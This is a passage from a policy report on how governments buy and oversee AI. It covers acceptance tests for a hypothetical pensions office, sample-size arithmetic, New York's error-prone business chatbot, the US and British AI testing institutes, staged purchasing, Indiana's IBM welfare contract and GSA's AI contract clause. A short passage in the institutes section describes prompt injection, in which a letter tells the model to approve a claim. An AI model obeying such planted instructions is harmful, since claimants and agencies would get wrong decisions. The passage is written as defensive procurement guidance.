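Kuehnert and colleagues don't recommend abandoning the FactSheet, but they advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from it alone. They also advise agencies to follow up with vendors on thin answers. One vendor, asked when its product performed badly, wrote that this would "totally depend on the use case". An official could reply by describing the intended use and asking for results on it. For evidence of quality, the researchers point to independent audits, trials in a closed environment and testing. They also suggest that governments tell each other how past purchases turned out.

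### Why frontier models are harder to check

A frontier model is harder to check than Watson for Oncology, which gave one kind of advice that hospitals could compare with their own doctors' choices. Civil servants may use a frontier model to draft letters, translate forms, write code and summarise case files, and its accuracy at one of these tasks is a poor guide to its accuracy at the others. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, told GAO that AI services are so varied and complex that no well-defined universal tests for them exist.

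Vendors also replace their models often, and a test result applies only to the version tested. The General Services Administration runs the same tests on leading models over time for USAi, its platform for federal staff. Its officials told GAO that they need this to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

Model developers usually advertise their scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. If those questions and answers are in the enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, that a model was trained on, the model may score well by reproducing them. In July 2026 NIST (2026) started a programme that tests volunteers' models on data it keeps hidden from developers. Scores on the same hidden data are easier to compare. But the programme began with only three tasks, and a developer that expects to do badly can choose not to take part.

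Companies also run most of the evaluations themselves, choosing the questions, the settings and which results to publish. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models too, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. But those institutes mostly don't measure how well a model does a particular office job, so a buyer who wants to know that must rely almost entirely on tests by the companies or their chosen assessors.

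### An acceptance test for the pensions office

In an acceptance test, a system must reach a pass mark, set in advance, on the agency's own cases before the agency pays for it or extends its use. The White House budget office's April 2025 guidance takes a similar approach. Under that guidance, according to GAO, agencies should test AI products before awarding a contract. Independent evaluations should use data that the vendor cannot see and that is as close as possible to what the system will handle in use.

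The guidance leaves the details to each agency. Suppose a pensions office wants a tool built on a frontier model to draft replies to letters.

To choose test cases, the office draws letters at random from the past year's post. Managers would tend to pick clear or memorable letters, while a random draw also includes bad scans and letters that ask three questions at once. The office should draw extra letters of rare but serious types, such as those from recently widowed people, and report their results separately.

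The vendor's engineers should not see the test letters beforehand, because they could tune the tool to them. The model usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the letters pass through them during the test, but the contract can forbid the vendor to store the letters or train on them. The General Services Administration's contract language for USAi, for example, limits vendors' access to records of what staff type. Once the vendor has seen which letters its tool got wrong, the office should draw new ones for any retest, because engineers can fix those mistakes without improving the tool in general.

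The office sets the pass mark before anyone sees a result, by deciding which mistakes are serious and how many it will accept. A wrong amount or deadline is serious, while a clumsy sentence is not. If staff set the mark afterwards, they may be tempted to put it just below the score of the tool they already like.

To compare the tool with present practice, the office has clerks answer the same letters under ordinary working conditions. A tool that makes a serious mistake in 3% of replies is an improvement if the clerks' rate is 4%, but six times worse if their rate is 0.5%. The office should also test the tool in the arrangement it will use. If a clerk will check every draft, the office should score the letter sent after the check, because the clerk might catch nearly all the tool's mistakes or might start trusting it and miss them.

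Two experienced caseworkers mark every reply without knowing whether a clerk or the tool wrote it, and a third settles disagreements. They judge each reply against pension law. Checking only whether the tool agreed with the clerk would repeat the weakness of the Watson concordance studies, which treated the doctors' choice as correct. Caseworkers may still recognise a chatbot's style, but putting all the replies in the same template makes this less likely.

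If the contract allows testing after purchase, the office repeats the test on new letters whenever the vendor changes the model.

This test is cheap compared with most software projects. With 150 letters, two replies to each, and two markers each spending ten minutes on every reply, the marking takes 100 hours. The office would need someone who understands sampling to design the test, but it already employs people who know about pensions and can mark the replies.

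Each test covers only one use, so an agency that gives all its staff a general assistant can't test everything they might do with it. It could test the few uses where a mistake would do the most harm, prohibit some others until someone has tested them, and leave the rest to staff judgment. For example, an unhelpful meeting summary wastes a few minutes, and a formal test of meeting summaries might cost more than it saves.

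### How many cases are enough

Even if the tool answers every test letter without a serious mistake, the office can't conclude that it never makes one. By a common rule of thumb called the rule of three, if there are no errors in n cases, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule comes from asking how lucky a bad tool would have to be. If its true error rate is p, it gets one letter right with probability 1 − p, and n letters in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants to rule out any rate at which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so it solves

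(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. To show that the error rate is below 2%, the office needs about 3/0.02 = 150 clean cases. It needs about 300 to show a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%.

A clean run of 150 is a harsh test for a reasonably good tool. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, half the limit. The chance of no errors in 150 letters is 0.99 to the power of 150, or about 22%, so the office would reject this acceptable tool almost four times in five. It can avoid this by testing more letters and allowing a few mistakes:

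| Letters tested | Serious mistakes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | If it is 1% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 500 | 4 | 89% | 44% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 12 | over 99% | 79% | 4% |

All three tests are about equally good at stopping a tool with a 2% error rate. The larger ones are much less likely to reject a good tool, but marking 1,000 letters would take more than 600 hours on the same assumptions. An office could start with 150 letters and test more only if the tool makes one or two mistakes, as long as it writes down this rule before testing. Otherwise it may keep testing until the result looks acceptable.

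The arithmetic assumes that the test letters are a random sample of the letters the tool will receive. If pension law changes or the public starts writing different letters, the old result no longer applies. The result also covers only the average error rate across all letters. If three of the 150 letters came from bereaved spouses and the tool got all three right, its error rate on such letters could still be more than half. Testing several tools also makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If ten vendors each offer a tool with a 2% error rate, there is about a 40% chance that at least one gets through 150 letters without a mistake.

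### New York's business chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in October 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information". Two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024 by asking it questions. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also said businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

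The city launched a chatbot with these faults despite whatever testing it did, and an acceptance test would almost certainly have prevented that. The city could have written test questions from the rules it already had. If the chatbot got one answer in ten wrong, the chance that 50 randomly chosen questions would reveal no mistake was about one in 200. The foundations of the chatbot alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and marking a few hundred answers would have added very little.

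The city left the chatbot online after the newsrooms published their findings. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), new warnings on its page told users to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The warnings made the page less misleading but took away most of the chatbot's purpose, since a business owner who has to look up the rule anyway gains little from it. Mayor Eric Adams said the city was finding the problems and would fix them. The city did improve some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at the university, calling the approach "reckless and irresponsible."

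Adams's defence has some merit, because developers do improve software by watching people use it, and models improved quickly after 2023. But a closed trial with business owners who knew the rules would have shown the same faults without misleading anyone who relied on the answers.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that the city would scrap the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and estimating its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended", after more than two years. Mamdani was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap, and a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reports. The evidence that ended the project therefore came from journalists, who had tested the chatbot after its release and at no cost to the city.

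The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, an overhaul of New York City's digital services on which the city had spent $100 million. A better model from Microsoft would not have fixed MyCity's management problems. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that MyCity had poor project management and contract oversight.

### What the government institutes test

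Cities and small agencies might prefer to rely on tests by specialists. The United States and Britain each have a government institute that evaluates frontier models. The American one, part of NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives that count and announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

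These evaluations concentrate on national security. Developers often give testers models with weakened or removed safeguards, so that they can see what the models could do if misused. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it reveals much less about the product an agency buys, which has its safeguards on and is packaged with the vendor's own software. For example, a finding that a model is poor at designing biological weapons doesn't help a pensions office decide whether the model can explain a widow's entitlement.

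Findings on security are more useful to a buyer. The pensions office's tool would read letters from strangers, and a letter might tell the model to approve the claim. A model that easily obeys such instructions is a risk in any office that connects it to case files, whatever the task. The US centre has published research on security weaknesses in Chinese models, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The pensions office would still have to test its own set-up, because the damage a hijacked model can do depends on which files and systems it can reach.

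In late 2024 the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release and published the results, which covered skills such as biology and hacking. The British institute has also released Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which a government office with a few engineers could use to run its own acceptance test.

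### A pause in publication

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. That month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish. In the letter, which his office released, he argued that more published research would help developers of models and benchmarks.

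The centre's position was still weak in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. That is possible, but a buyer would have more reason to trust a centre that could publish a bad result without anyone's approval.

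The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press reports that it has stopped. Its publications list at NIST includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026; an entry on GLM-5.3, released in August; and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. But American agencies are unlikely to buy Chinese models. If the centre has stopped publishing on the American models they do buy, they have lost the reports that would help them most. Federal experts may still see some results, because evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests, but city councils have no such access.

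One reason for some secrecy is that a detailed report on how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer had fixed the weakness. Another is that the agreements are voluntary, and companies might share less if every poor result became public. Publishing a summary after a delay would solve most of the first problem, but the second is harder to solve without a law that requires companies to take part.

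The centre's work on methods may be more useful to agencies than its scores. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models on USAi, and NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA says the two will also test models in real federal workflows and write checklists that other agencies can use. In August NIST published a draft four-stage method for building tailored evaluations, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A checklist could spare the pensions office from working out the sampling by itself, though its letters would still need marking.

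### Who pays the assessor

Agencies can also use private assessors, as the US government already does for cloud computing. Dudley reports that cloud companies pay the "independent" assessors who verify their security claims. An assessor who fails a client may lose it, and a company that expects a bad report can look for a more lenient assessor. This can affect the results even if nobody lies, because assessors may give clients the benefit of the doubt, or strict assessors may gradually lose business.

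Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and investors still find the audits useful. But auditors work to detailed common standards, and investors can sue over false accounts. AI assessors have no agreed test to apply, so it is harder to tell a generous judgement from an honest one. However, a company is more likely to open its systems to an assessor it has hired than to one working for a customer.

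The Federation of American Scientists proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors. Such a body could charge companies for assessments and choose the assessors itself, so that companies could not shop around. It would need a reliable source of money and some protection from political pressure, or it might end up in the same position as the US centre.

Buyers could also share the cost of an assessment. If 40 councils wanted the same kind of chatbot and a thorough assessment cost $200,000, each would pay $5,000. They would have to agree on what to test, and each would still need a smaller test on its own rules, since a chatbot that answers correctly about one city's law on cash payments may get another's wrong. A council with only a company-paid assessment can still ask whether the company could have blocked publication and whether it tried another assessor first.

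## Buying in stages, with a decision to stop built in

A test of a vendor's product is useful only if the agency can still act on the result. That is hard if the product does badly after the agency has signed for a full rollout, or if it does well and there is no money for the next step. In a staged purchase, the agency spends a small amount first and decides in advance what it will do if the trial succeeds or fails.

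### How a staged purchase works

The hypothetical pensions office could begin by writing down what it needs without naming a product. Suppose it takes twelve working days on average to answer a letter, and wants to cut that to five without serious mistakes becoming more common. A chatbot might achieve that, but so might extra clerks or a simpler approval process. Because the target doesn't assume any of these, the office can compare them.

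If AI looks promising, the office pays three vendors the same fixed fee to try their tools for three months on the same kind of letters. Paying gives it a contract, so it can insist on rights to the results. Each vendor also quotes a price for all forty branches before the trial, while it still has rivals. When the US Army was buying AI to improve targeting in a new combat vehicle, it learned the price before crews had got used to the system, when it was easier to refuse. According to GAO, the Army turned down proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have totalled more than $500 million a year.

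Before the trials start, the office sets the pass mark for its acceptance test, sets a decision date and names the official who will decide. That official should control the budget and should not have championed the tool. If the official has not approved a tool by the decision date, the project ends.

The office also reserves money for the next stage, so that it can expand a successful trial without waiting for a new budget. If a tool passes, the office signs for ten branches and then, after another decision, for the rest. The contract should let the office stop at either point, at a cost fixed in advance, without proving that the vendor did anything wrong. It should also require the vendor to hand over the office's data and keep the service running until a replacement is ready.

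### What a trial is worth

Suppose a $20 million rollout has a 30% chance of yielding benefits of $60 million and otherwise yields nothing. An agency that commits to the whole rollout at once loses $2 million on average (0.3 × 60 − 20 = −2), so it would do better to buy nothing.

Now suppose the agency first runs a $1 million trial that always shows correctly whether the system works. It then pays for the rollout only in the 30% of cases where the system works, and gains $40 million each time. The expected gain is 0.3 × $40 million − $1 million = $11 million.

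Real trials make mistakes. If this one passes 80% of good systems and 20% of bad ones, there are four possible outcomes:

| System | Trial result | Chance | Gain or loss from the rollout | Chance × gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | 24% | +$40 million | +$9.6 million |
| Good | Fail | 6% | None, no rollout | 0 |
| Bad | Pass | 14% | −$20 million | −$2.8 million |
| Bad | Fail | 56% | None, no rollout | 0 |

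The last column adds up to $6.8 million, or $5.8 million after subtracting the cost of the trial. Even a fairly unreliable trial turns a bad purchase into a good one. But a system that passes still has only a 63% chance of being good (24 in 38), which is a reason to expand to ten branches before forty.

All of this gain depends on the agency stopping when the trial fails. If it expands the system regardless of the result, it pays for both the trial and the rollout, and its expected loss grows to $3 million.

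Trying several vendors can raise the value further. If three vendors each have an independent 30% chance of a good system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. With perfect trials at $1 million each, the expected gain is about $23 million. But vendors' chances are rarely independent. If all three tools would fail because the agency's records are too messy, the second and third trials cost another $2 million without improving the chance of success. An agency should therefore check its records before it pays any vendor.

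The example also shows why finance officials dislike reserving money for a second stage. The trial has a 62% chance of failing, which would leave the $20 million unspent. A government could instead pool the reserves of several projects. Five such trials would need $38 million for rollouts on average, compared with $100 million if each project held its own reserve, though the pool would need some margin in case more trials succeed than expected.

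### The American rules

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidance on buying AI that covers more than testing. The memo, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts extended after that date.

The requirement to test products before choosing one applies only "to the greatest extent practicable". That gives agencies wide discretion, and GAO's summary of the memo lists testing before award among the practices that agencies are only encouraged to follow. Where they can, agencies should also see a product demonstrated in conditions close to real use, including on their own networks.

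To make it easier to leave a vendor, contracts must include protections such as the right to move data and models elsewhere, help transferring knowledge to a successor, and rights to code and models the vendor produces under the contract. OMB also recommends favouring vendors that publish uniform prices and avoid practices that push an agency towards a single supplier, such as minimum spends and exclusive discounts. The memo has no specific rule on free or nearly free trials, although these can have the same effect.

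Contracts must also make clear who owns what and permanently bar the vendor from using an agency's non-public data, or the system's output, to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

These rules cover much of a staged purchase, but agencies can follow all of them without committing to stop. The memo comes closest when it recommends that agencies decide, where practicable, what would make them retire a system, such as a rise in cost or a fall in performance. It does not require a pass mark, a named decision-maker or money for the next stage. It also excludes intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with some AI built in. The last exemption probably covers a word processor that suggests spellings, but not one that people buy mainly for its AI.

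OMB gave agencies until 29 December 2025 to bring their purchasing policies into line with its memo. It is hard to tell how far they have done so. GAO's review covered contracts awarded up to February 2025, before the memo existed, so it can't show whether agencies now test more before they buy. It does show that four large agencies had no system for passing on what they learned.

Officials at Veterans Affairs had told GAO that standard contract terms would help them, but these took longer to arrive. GSA issued AI terms for new contracts at the start of October 2026, a year after the memo began to apply to new purchases. It used a "deviation", an authorised departure from the normal regulations that staff can use before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The terms included changes that industry groups had asked for and had an effective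 date of 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Very few contracts can have run under them long enough to show whether they work.

### Maven

The Pentagon's Maven programme uses AI to pick out potential targets in images for people to assess. It moved to something like staged purchasing after its early contracts proved too vague to hold vendors to their deliverables. They were vague because the Defense Department had wanted the technology as quickly as possible.

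Officials then began giving relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and testing the products before committing to larger purchases. They also wrote more specific requirements into each round of follow-on contracts. When GAO reported, they were adding performance measures for the models before awarding the next contracts. Lawyers, programme staff and contract staff also met for two days to work out what data rights the government needed to keep later rounds competitive. Officials said afterwards that they still wanted more training on data rights.

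Maven's early haste may have been reasonable, because in 2018 hardly anyone in government could have written a good specification for such a system. Officials learned what to ask for from the first contracts, but they would have learned the same from smaller ones at less risk. GAO relies mainly on the officials' own account of the improvement and doesn't report how many vendors dropped out or how much better the later models were. Its findings therefore show that a large programme can buy this way, but not how much Maven gained from it. M-25-22 may not apply to Maven, which is probably a national security system.

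### USAi

GSA told GAO that it was testing AI products for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its platform offering several vendors' models. It chose to pay by usage because it expected most employees to use the platform lightly. It also varied the price with the difficulty of the task so that agencies would not pay for an advanced model to answer a simple question.

Usage pricing suits a staged purchase because it removes the jump in cost between a pilot and a full service. An agency can go from 50 users to 5,000 without a new licence deal, and can go back down if the tool works poorly. But usage pricing also means nobody has to decide whether to expand, so use can grow month by month until the agency depends on a tool that nobody approved for full service. An agency could require that decision by setting a monthly bill, say $10,000, above which a named official must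 review the evidence before use can grow further.

USAi was free to agencies until GSA began charging for it around the beginning of September 2026 (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Agencies that had built USAi into their work during the free period faced the same problem as customers of a vendor's free trial, except that GSA doesn't profit from them. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reports that GSA aims to pass its negotiated discounts on to agencies and to handle the buying and testing for them. That could help a small agency with no AI specialists, though GSA's general tests can't replace a test on the agency's own cases.

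### Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to overhaul how the state decided who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. The governor, Mitch Daniels, had called the existing system the worst in America. The technology predated today's AI. People would apply online or through call centres, and staff would process scanned documents centrally instead of meeting applicants in county offices.

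Indiana planned to buy in stages, with IBM introducing the system region by region, starting with a pilot in 12 of the state's 92 counties. In *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016), the Indiana Supreme Court described immediate problems in the pilot counties with the call centre, late decisions and staff not following procedures. The state approved the expansion anyway, and by May 2008, less than seven months after the pilot began, the system covered 59 counties.

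The state's lawyers later said that the welfare agency had suggested waiting until the problems were fixed, according to *Indiana*, an Indianapolis Business Journal report on the court filings. The agency gave way after IBM assured it that a larger rollout would bring economies of scale and improve performance. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and it conflicts with officials' praise for the project at the time, which the lawyers described as "an effort to be professional". Either way, the process did not require the state to hold back a region until the previous one worked.

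A simple rule could have paused the expansion. Government Technology reported that the participating counties had approved 85% of applications within 30 days before the change, and that a federal official then wrote to the state about declining timeliness in the pilot region. The state could have refused to add any county until the pilot counties had returned to 85% for three months in a row. Pausing would have left most counties on a system the governor thought terrible, but it would not have required anyone to prove whose fault the delays were.

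Floods and a recession followed in 2008, and applications rose sharply. The state also expanded IBM's duties eleven times during the project. In October 2008 a senior state official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. Five months later a new head of the welfare agency sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM agreed to a plan to fix them, but in October 2009 the state cancelled the contract, having paid more than $437 million.

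### What the contract left unsettled

The contract ran to more than 160 pages, plus 44 attachments, and contained many performance measures. But the penalties for inaccurate decisions were to apply only after the system had reached all 92 counties, which never happened, so they were not in force during the expansion, when they would have been most useful. The two sides did agree to bring forward some of the timeliness targets.

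The contract also did not say how many missed targets would justify cancelling for poor performance. The state had to show a breach, or a series of them, that was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". In 2012 a trial judge, David Dreyer, decided that the state had not proved this and awarded IBM money. Law360 (2012) quotes his view that "Neither party deserves to win this case". An appeal court disagreed with Dreyer, as did the state's Supreme Court in 2016.

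IBM had missed targets for timeliness and paid the agreed penalties. Dreyer treated the payments as a substitute for performance, but the Supreme Court pointed to a clause that preserved the state's right to cancel. Unlike Dreyer, the Supreme Court also ruled that the recession, the floods and the surge in applications for a new health plan didn't count in IBM's favour, because the contract had procedures for such events. IBM had not used them for the recession or the floods, and the state had already paid it extra for the health plan.

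The last dispute was over what the state could recover. After leaving IBM, Indiana adopted a different and more expensive system that put decisions back in local offices. Nearly ten years after the cancellation, David's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) upheld damages of $128 million, mostly for the cost of that change. The state owed IBM $49.5 million, so IBM had to pay about $78 million, less than a fifth of what it had received.

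Justice Slaughter dissented on the damages. He argued that IBM had never agreed to build the new system, and that the state was now better off than if IBM had kept its promises. He warned that vendors might respond by refusing to work for Indiana or by charging it more. This is a fair warning about strict terms in general, but a staged contract reduces the risk for both sides, because a vendor that knows its maximum loss at each stage has less reason to raise its price to cover unknown losses.

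Indiana's contract with IBM let the state cancel without proving fault whenever it judged this to be in its interest. The state instead alleged bad performance, probably because leaving without cause would have cost it more. Leaving was harder than staying because the state had transferred 1,500 caseworkers to one of IBM's partners in 2007. A critic told IBJ before the cancellation that it was "unthinkable to pull the plug because those guys run the system now". Indiana was still able to cancel, partly because it took over IBM's agreements with subcontractors for $40 million and kept IBM's equipment for $9.5 million. The exit terms helped it replace IBM without rebuilding everything, but it needed them when the rollout reached its twelfth county and used them only after the fifty-ninth.

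### Delay, small vendors and new models

The main objection to buying in stages is that it takes longer. Suppose the $60 million benefit in the earlier example comes as $12 million a year for five years, and newer technology then replaces the system even if the agency started using it late. A trial that delays the rollout by a year then loses $12 million in benefits if the system is good, and the value of the imperfect trial falls from $5.8 million to $2.9 million. A two-year delay, which is how long officials at Veterans Affairs said a standard contract can take, cuts that value to almost nothing.

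The delay matters even more when a system is likely to work. If the chance of success were 60% instead of 30%, committing at once would be worth $16 million. Running the imperfect trial first would raise that to $16.6 million if it caused no delay, but lower it to $10.8 million if it caused a year's delay. A department buying a product that several similar departments already use successfully should probably skip the trial and negotiate good exit terms.

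Most of the delay comes from running a second purchase after the trial, and an agency can avoid much of it by holding one competition for the whole job. Vendors bid for both the trial and a priced option on the rollout, so a successful trial leads straight to the larger contract. The Defense Department's special agreements can already cover both a prototype and the production that follows. Officials elsewhere are also looking for faster methods. Bennet (2026), in *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*, reports that all three agencies are changing how they buy to keep up with AI.

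Small trials can also favour vendors who can afford to lose money on them. Suppose a trial costs a small company $400,000 to run, and it has a one in four chance of winning a contract that would earn it $1 million in profit. If the agency paid nothing for the trial, the company would lose $150,000 on average, so it would not bid. With a $250,000 fee, it would gain $100,000 on average. Paying four vendors that fee would cost the agency $1 million, the same as the trial in the earlier example.

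Even with a fee, a rich vendor can underprice the rollout and raise the price later, so the agency should compare bids on the cost of the whole contract, including a maximum renewal price. It should also run only as many trials as its experts can judge properly. Some members of the English hospital panels that chose AI for chest scans had trouble comparing even written bids.

The objection that models change faster than the process is partly a reason to buy in stages. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. An agency with a one-year contract can leave a product that falls behind, while one that signed for ten years, as Indiana did, has to argue or pay to get out.

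Rapid changes in AI models weaken the evidence from a trial. If the pensions office takes nine months to choose a tool, the vendor may have replaced the model before the office signs. A contract that specifies the result, such as the share of replies without a serious mistake, isn't tied to an old model, and a short retest just before signing would show whether the new one passes. The results of a failed trial also go out of date. A tool that made too many mistakes in 2025 might pass easily now, so the office should record which version it rejected and why, and let the vendor apply again with a new one. Since its marking guide would already be written, the office could test 150 new letters in a couple of weeks.

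## Overseeing a model that the vendor can change or withdraw

By the time the pensions office has tested a tool and signed a contract for all forty branches, it knows a good deal about one version of the model, but it may not use that version for long. The model usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can replace it overnight without changing the screen that clerks see.

Vendors also decide when a model retires. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that a version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would retire on 30 November, which gave customers 61 days to move. Zava (2026) describes this case in the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* and adds that OpenAI planned to close its own evaluation tool on the same day, so customers who kept their test cases there had to move those too. Prices can also change, as they did when the $1 deals for federal agencies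 ended. A government can also cut off its own agencies' access to a model.

### The American contract clause

GSA's AI clause for new contracts, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", has been in force since 19 October 2026 and covers some of these events. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or an office program in which a large language model (the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of long-running contracts through which agencies buy commercial products.

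A vendor must tell the agency about certain changes within seven calendar days. Will quotes the trigger as a "material change that materially increases" bias in the output, weakens safety guardrails or limits on behaviour, or makes the output less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and what harm the vendor found.

The seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, so the notice may come long after the change itself. Suppose an update raises the share of the pensions office's letters with a serious mistake from 1% to 4%. The vendor takes four weeks to notice and gives notice on the last permitted day. At 3,000 letters each working day, the office will have sent 75,000 letters by then, including about 2,250 extra with serious mistakes. The office could notice the problem before the vendor does if it checked its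 own letters.

When a vendor plans to replace a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the new one while the old one still runs, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. A vendor that builds on another company's model need only pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it can. Zava points out that neither rule guarantees access.

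The government may also run its own automated tests on the system its staff use, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools. Testing this system is more useful than testing a demonstration copy, because the vendor's settings and the agency's documents both affect the answers. The agency can suspend use at any time.

The June draft defined government data as everything the government submitted to the model and everything the model produced under the contract, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The final clause adds "government usage context", which means records that result from the government's use of the model and reveal how the government works. For example, a log showing that tax inspectors had asked thousands of questions about restaurants in one city would suggest where the next audits would be, even if it named no taxpayer. Companies that provide hosting, support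 or security may see government data only as far as the contract requires. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the data and anything derived from it, including "fine-tuned model weights", and document the deletion.

The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those staff accept by clicking a button. Otherwise, a vendor could change its terms online without renegotiating the contract.

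If the government terminates for cause, the vendor may have to pay for decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. For the ministry of 50,000 staff, with an order worth $9 million a year, that is at most $2.25 million. The ministry's switching cost was $12 million, mostly staff time, which may not count as decommissioning. The payment would help with the technical work but leave most of the switching cost uncovered.

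### The companies' objections

GSA first circulated a version of its AI clause in January 2026 and published a formal draft on 17 June, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The June draft drew more than 75 comments, many of them hostile. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies were mainly concerned about who would be responsible for a model that one company makes and another supplies.

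Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models that anyone can download, objected that the rules could bind a model's publisher even if the publisher never received any government data. It argued that publishers could not comply, so the government would lose access to their models. Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its own platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. In its comments, BSA, a software industry association, also wanted to exempt most service providers because they would probably be unable to comply.

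Each objection is reasonable by itself, but if GSA had accepted all of them in full, an agency using a downloadable model through a commercial platform would have had nobody to hold to account. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, argued that "contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control". But a contractor controls which models it offers and what it promises about them, and it can negotiate for notice from its suppliers, which an agency several steps removed cannot.

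Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. It argued that GSA had no authority to make a rule for the whole government and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. Some companies warned that they might avoid selling through GSA. Agencies would be worse off if good vendors left, although a company that expects to sell AI to the government for years has a strong reason to stay.

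PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, was less negative. It welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and its protection for contractors' intellectual property, but asked GSA to phase the rules in. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) objected to the "material change" wording.

GSA accepted several of these points in the final version:

| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
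|---|---|---|
| Contractors' own use of AI | Not clearly excluded | Excluded unless the government receives or uses the tool, or the contracting officer decides otherwise |
| Subcontractors | Duties depended on a company's role | Duties depend on whether a company handles government data |
| Checking AI suppliers | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
| Political content | "Unbiased AI principles" and a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
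| Suspending use | Until the vendor had dealt with performance problems | At any time |

The rule on subcontractors follows Nvidia's suggestion that "obligations should follow the data". The change on suspension went against the vendors, who could have argued under the June wording that they had fixed the problem and the agency should resume. Under the final wording, the agency needs no particular reason to stop.

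Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that the June version of the clause had already replaced "change management" with "change notification", so an agency learns of changes but can't veto them. A veto would be hard to operate because a vendor with thousands of customers can't keep a separate old model running for each one that objects.

### What remains in dispute

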